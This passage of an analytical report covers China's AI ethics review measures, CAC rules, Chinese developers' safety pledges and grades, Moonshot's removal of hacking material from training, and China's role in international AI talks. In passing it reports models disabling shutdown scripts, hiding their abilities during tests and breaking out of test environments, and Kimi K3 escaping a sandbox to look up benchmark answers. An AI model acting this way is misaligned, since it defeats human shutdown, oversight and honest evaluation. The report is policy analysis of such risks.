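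A project can skip the second review if the authorities already register or approve it under another system that covers ethics. The measures name synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI as areas where this can happen. MIIT's (2026) commentary *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The wording of the measures allows for other areas, so approval as a medical device might also count if the regulator checked ethics as well as safety.

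### Weak points

The company appoints most of the reviewers and pays for their work. It must protect their independence, but reviewers who reject a profitable product still go against the company that pays them. Under the 2023 measures, organisations also investigate their own violations first, although a higher authority takes over when the organisation itself or its managers are suspects. Hospitals and universities review their own research too, so self-review is not unique to China or to AI.

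Outsiders, however, have little chance to check the results. Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and report to it every year, and anyone may complain to the authorities. The 2023 measures call for public review procedures but do not require committees to publish their decisions. A company could therefore follow all the rules while the public knows as little about its committee as it did about Megvii's.

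Penalties are another weak point. The ministries could not create new administrative penalties, because Chinese law does not allow this in an ordinary ministerial notice. Offenders are instead liable under the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2022 opinions had mentioned stopping projects, recovering funds and temporarily banning people from government-funded research. Losing public money is a serious threat to a university laboratory, but much less so to a company with private investors. If a company skips the review but handles its data lawfully, it is hard to tell what it risks beyond an order to stop.

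The measures also treat "public order" as an ethical concern alongside human dignity and health, and the second item on their high-risk list concerns influence on public opinion. People in any country might worry about algorithms that manipulate voters, but in China the Party decides what disturbs public order, so a committee could find an ethical fault in a chatbot that discusses banned subjects. CSET's translators read the draft that way, as requiring organisations to confirm that their technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The wording is the translators', not the ministries', but it is a fair reading given how the Party ranks political security.

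In practice, the expert panels may review few systems of this kind. The CAC already requires providers to register the algorithm or model, a step called filing, for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, a category nearly identical to this one. Its rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media also require providers to set up ethics review systems. If the authorities accept these requirements as covering ethics, the exemption will move most of the politically sensitive cases from panels of scientists to the CAC. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the measures contain no such requirement.

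### What is known of practice

The law firm Han Kun (2023) reported in *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》*, its note on the draft general measures, that a fair number of AI companies had already begun to set up ethics committees. That is more than Arcesati had found two years earlier, though a committee's existence is weak evidence that it does anything, as Megvii's case shows.

MIIT's plans suggest that the system was still at an early stage in 2026. On 9 May the ministry announced a pilot programme in provinces with national zones for AI innovation, citing algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) gives the details. Each province was to nominate one or two cities, which would set up committees and service centres, assess real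 projects and collect cases in a database. The programme ran from 1 June to 30 November and was also meant to produce more than five standards. MIIT promised successful regions publicity, funding and favourable policies.

Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert re-examinations during those six months. That is a very low target, given that the three kinds of AI project had been on MOST's list since December 2023, and it suggests that re-examinations were not yet routine. The cities were to write up their results after the programme ended, so there is little evidence so far of what reviewers rejected or changed.

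A market for reviews is forming. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, planned to speed up work on a service centre in the second half of 2026. The centre would both review projects and advise companies, which the measures allow. Combining the two roles may help small firms that cannot find seven qualified people, but a centre could then assess a project it had helped to prepare.

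Others hope to automate part of the review process. In July, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai released the second version of an AI agent system for ethics reviews, according to the university's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026). Zhu Yanran's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) reports that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in MIIT's sector, wants to turn abstract principles into measurable technical indicators. Such indicators would make it harder for a company to pass a review on good intentions alone, but they are better suited to measuring a product's accuracy across groups of patients than to deciding whether it should exist.

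The gap described in judgment 2 has narrowed in one respect. Organisations doing sensitive AI research must now follow an ethics review procedure that covers questions regulators ignored in 2021. It is still unknown whether the procedure changes many products.

### The CAC's binding rules

The CAC moved faster and more forcefully. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI regulation, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), explains that they require services to let users turn off personalised recommendations and forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. Services that can influence public opinion must also file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI that August. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with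 visible marks for users and hidden ones in the file's data. These rules both protect consumers and control information, and the same filing system serves both purposes.

The CAC also enforces its rules on a large scale. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included services that had skipped the required filing and tools that undressed people in photographs or copied faces and voices without permission. Lawmakers added AI to the Cybersecurity Law that October, and the amendment took effect in January 2026. The CAC's figures do not show how many removals were political, but they do show that companies can expect consequences for breaking its rules. For online services, the gap between principles and practice has therefore narrowed considerably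 since 2021, most of all where the Party's interest in controlling information coincides with the public's interest in protection.

### From ZAO to the 2025 target

The public's influence is also easiest to follow on synthetic media. According to the MERICS report, the labelling rule that followed the 2019 outcry over the face-swapping app ZAO also banned using deep learning to spread fake news. Both the labelling requirement and the ban addressed the authorities' worries about deception more than users' worries about their faces and data.

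The January 2023 rules later addressed the users' complaint by requiring services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. The 2025 labelling rules extended the 2019 idea to text, images and virtual scenes. The outcry probably helped put synthetic media on the regulators' agenda, although concern about it was growing in many countries. The regulators chose which part of the problem to tackle first. Judgment 1 fits this history if "shape" means drawing attention to a problem, but not if it means deciding on the solution.

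China largely met the first deadline in the State Council's 2017 plan, which called for an initial system of laws, ethical norms and security assessments by the end of 2025. By then the CAC's rules, the general ethics measures and the new rules on facial recognition were all in force, and security assessments were part of the filing system. The special ethics measures for AI missed the deadline by less than three months. China still had no general AI law, but the plan had not clearly promised one by then. Han Kun concluded in April 2026 that the regulatory system, from the recommendation rules to new rules on AI services that imitate human companions, had largely taken shape. However, the State Council's target did not cover how often the rules would be used, and a province could meet MIIT's target for expert re-examinations with three cases.

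## Safety pledges by Chinese model developers and China's part in international talks

Arcesati published her report 17 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The companies it covered sold cameras, apps and driving systems, and the Chinese scholars in Zhu's sample wrote mostly about privacy, equality and human agency. Those worries remain, but Chinese officials and developers now also discuss the danger that people could misuse large models, above all for hacking, or lose control of them. Neither danger received much attention in the 2021 report.

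The change shows in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a new version every September since 2024. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still covers biased algorithms and careless handling of personal data. But in the preface, the committee writes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether it will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. The committee also cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of test environments into real systems.

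Developers outside China had responded to such worries with safety commitments, which are voluntary public promises to test their models for serious risks and limit those risks. Chinese developers began making such commitments in 2024. The commitments closely resemble the ethics principles that Arcesati doubted, so if judgment 2 is right, little should have come of them.

### Two pledges in 2024

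On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to define when a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

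Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies had joined the list by 7 February 2025, just before the French summit.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments, a domestic pledge organised by the AI Industry Alliance, which had also drafted the Joint Pledge of 2019. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the pledge, because he found the wording so close in places. The signatories promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats, to be open about what the models could do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Their promises on data security and open-source models went further than Seoul's.

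The Chinese pledge put much less weight on red lines, the levels of risk at which a company must stop. Singer suggests that the government wanted to signal its support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. The weaker emphasis also makes the pledge harder to break, because it is less obvious when a company has failed to be open about risks than when it has failed to publish a framework by a given date.

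Singer expects the pledge to matter anyway, because the alliance's earlier recommendations formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That would give companies a route into rule-making, which would support judgment 1. But MIIT guides the alliance, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies were advising the ministry or being used to test its plans.

### Grades for Chinese and American developers

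The best evidence of what followed is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index found no published safety framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Z.ai was by then about 16 months past the Seoul deadline. DeepSeek's case is less clear-cut, because the December pledge did not commit it to thresholds like those agreed in Seoul. The failure is not limited to Chinese companies, since Mistral, a French company that signed in Seoul, also received an F for its safety framework.

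FLI collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies against fixed standards in the areas they knew best, and FLI averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. FLI also gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European norms. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in three of the six areas.

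| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D |
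| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

All three Chinese developers failed on risk assessment, the area closest to what the pledges promised because it includes tests for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, where they ranked above Meta. That area includes watermarks and user privacy, which Chinese law also regulates, and FLI attributes the two companies' ratings largely to regulation rather than to their own leadership. It describes leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

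A low grade can mean that a company does little about safety or only that it publishes little, and FLI admits that the two are hard to tell apart. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, and answering was one of the indicators. Other indicators included reporting to the G7 and signing an EU code of practice, which a company with mostly Chinese customers has less reason to do.

Arcesati wrote that the gap between principles and practice was especially pronounced in China, but did not measure it. FLI's grades support this only in part. The three leading American developers are far ahead of the Chinese ones, but xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba. The grades also mostly measure practice rather than how far it falls short of promises, and the leading American developers have been getting worse at keeping theirs. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened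 or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line, a failing that companies without such published promises cannot show.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, follows Chinese developers more closely. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced models, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. But such research does not necessarily affect products. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described tests in which a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched the second version of its own platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models and announced that several models had crossed a key threshold.

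### What Moonshot removed

Hacking is also the risk on which Chinese developers have taken their most concrete steps. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, attracted worldwide attention in July 2026 with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify.

British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability that month. It scored 32 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark, against 24 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its choice, whereas the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, so the scores compare the models' abilities, not their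 safeguards. In August, K3 drew more scrutiny for escaping a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot released an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed cyberattack material from its training text and practice environments but kept general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

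Moonshot also measured the effect of the cuts with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released model still did far better than K3, which had solved 33.3 percent. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and the training in general coding probably also taught it a good deal about breaking software.

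Moonshot put the score of DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, at 85.7 percent. The cuts therefore made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than V4.1-Flash, when it would otherwise have been better. That fits Moonshot's stated aim fairly well, though it also means the public lost access to very little.

For an open model, removing training data makes more sense than training the model to refuse requests. TC260 notes that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. If the data was removed, a user who wants the missing skill has to train it back in, which takes data and expertise. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considered it unusual for a company to be so frank in a launch announcement about a deliberate cut.

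Moonshot had commercial reasons not to make the cuts. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) notes that models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had been climbing the leaderboards since K3's release. Moonshot says that open models help organisations find and repair flaws in their own software, so a security team might choose a stronger rival. But the cuts do not seem to have hurt the product much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

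Moonshot also had reasons to appear responsible. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and foreign governments had just documented K3's weak safeguards. A week before the launch, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot had presumably made its training decisions before the draft appeared, but it may have expected such rules. As in Megvii's case, good motives and commercial ones are hard to separate. Unlike Megvii, however, Moonshot changed its product and published figures on the change.

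In August, Z.ai took the smaller step of holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had missed the Seoul deadline, so a developer without a framework may still take precautions. But without a framework, outsiders cannot predict when the developer will take them, or object when it does not.

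### The state's framework, benchmark and standards

TC260 released the latest framework on 14 September 2026. It drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version, in 2024, set out principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines. The second refined the classes of risk and added principles for grading risks. The third has a long appendix on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and one of its five principles is that AI must always remain under human control. But the committee also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and the framework is guidance rather than law.

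*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that one of MIIT's research centres began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Companies may therefore help write the test that will be used to evaluate them. The benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human checks and cover 31 risks under six main headings: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Hacking and loss of control are not among the headings, most of which would have been familiar in 2021.

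In early November an official of China's economic planning agency announced safety standards for AI systems, from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies the rules would probably cover. The official also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and regular reviews to replace outdated provisions. He gave no dates for the standards, laws or reviews.

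On misuse and loss of control, the authorities have mostly produced guidance, drafts and plans, whereas the CAC has enforced binding rules on online content for years. One reason may be that the authorities do not expect to lose control of AI soon. According to Concordia AI, the state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models also published a report that acknowledged the danger but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says that planned standards for AI agents similarly concentrate on data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though they include ways for people to intervene.

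"Safety" also has a political meaning in these documents. TC260 lists the output of illegal information among the risks of AI models, and in China that can include political speech. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises a September 2026 article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. He wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to "China's political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned of AI-assisted hacking and espionage. A stronger safety regime could therefore protect both the public from dangerous models and the Party from criticism.

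### From guest to host

Arcesati's 2021 forecast about China's international role, which she based on a few memberships and drafting groups, has proved right. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, two weeks after launching its own Global AI Governance Initiative. It also issued a joint statement with France on AI governance and began an official dialogue on AI with the United States.

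China was more reserved at the Seoul summit, where it did not join 27 countries and the EU in agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Chinese companies put little emphasis on red lines in their own pledge seven months later.

China has since put more effort into events it hosts. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals. China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* judged at the time that it was unclear how anyone would carry out the plan and that the details of the organisation were vague. In 2026 Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time.

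An action plan on international AI ethics governance was also released at the conference on 17 July 2026, under the guidance of MIIT and others. It covers ethical governance throughout the life of AI systems, different treatment for different levels of risk, and cooperation across industrial chains, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). MIIT promised to help countries, especially developing ones, build their ability to govern AI. But the plan's call for countries to act "in light of their national conditions" leaves each government free to decide what ethics requires of it. In 2021 Arcesati had described Chinese experts helping to write UNESCO's text on AI ethics, whereas by 2026 MIIT was guiding a text of its own.

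### Sincere concern or a bid for influence

Several facts suggest that China is seeking influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the new world organisation will represent "China and its allies", including at the United Nations, while the CAC keeps its own system at home. TC260 used the 2026 framework to promote the organisation, and it listed other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Chen's article similarly ends with a call for open international rules and opposition to "hegemonism and technological barriers". Because China is under American chip sanctions, its calls for cooperation on safety also support its case for access to foreign technology.

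China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argues that the Party's goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

The argument that China is sincere relies on what its institutions do when diplomacy is not the main purpose. TC260 gives engineers specific examples of models resisting shutdown, and China's draft export controls would restrict its own companies' sales of hacking tools. Singer sees even China's habit of launching its own initiative before joining a foreign one as a possible sign of convergence, because officials can defend an idea at home only if it has Chinese roots.

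Both readings can be true. The Party has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls, or one that helps attackers shut down a power grid, so foreign governments do not need to place much trust in its motives on those subjects. They need to be more cautious when "safety" includes control of information, or when China offers a new institution as the place to define the term.

### Joint research with Europe

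Europeans and Chinese work together on AI much more in research than in diplomatic talks. In 2021, Arcesati urged the EU to write firm ethical standards for joint research. *AI Entanglements* (2023), which she wrote with Chang and two other MERICS colleagues, found 36,951 English-language papers on AI from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at a Chinese institution and one at a European institution. Such papers grew from about 5 percent of Europe's AI output in 2017 to about 10 percent in 2021. Their share of China's output rose only from 6 to 8 percent, because China's total output was growing faster than Europe's.

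Britain accounted for almost half of the joint papers, and in 2021 a fifth of its AI papers had Chinese co-authors. Germany came next with about 12 percent. The Chinese government was by far the most frequent funder disclosed in the papers.

Many of the papers had military or surveillance applications, such as target tracking and biometric recognition, and the team considered some of the Chinese partner institutions risky. Journalists in Denmark had revealed research ties with Chinese partners, including work with the camera maker Hikvision on using algorithms to monitor public opinion. This prompted universities and others there to tighten research security. The risk Arcesati had described in Chinese companies also existed in European universities.

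The figures are limited because the team counted papers by keyword without judging their quality, and left out patents and research in Chinese, the language of roughly 80 percent of China's papers in 2020. The team also contacted about 40 researchers and business people, but only eight agreed to interviews, all anonymous. Arcesati cited no interviews in 2021.

Arcesati and colleagues advised against ending research cooperation with China. China had become a leader in fields such as computer vision, so Europe would lose access to Chinese knowledge as well as protect its own. They recommended that European researchers check the partner, the project and its likely uses each time. One interviewee told them that individual researchers, rather than agreements between institutions, drive most of the cooperation, so a university's management may not know about a project until the paper appears.
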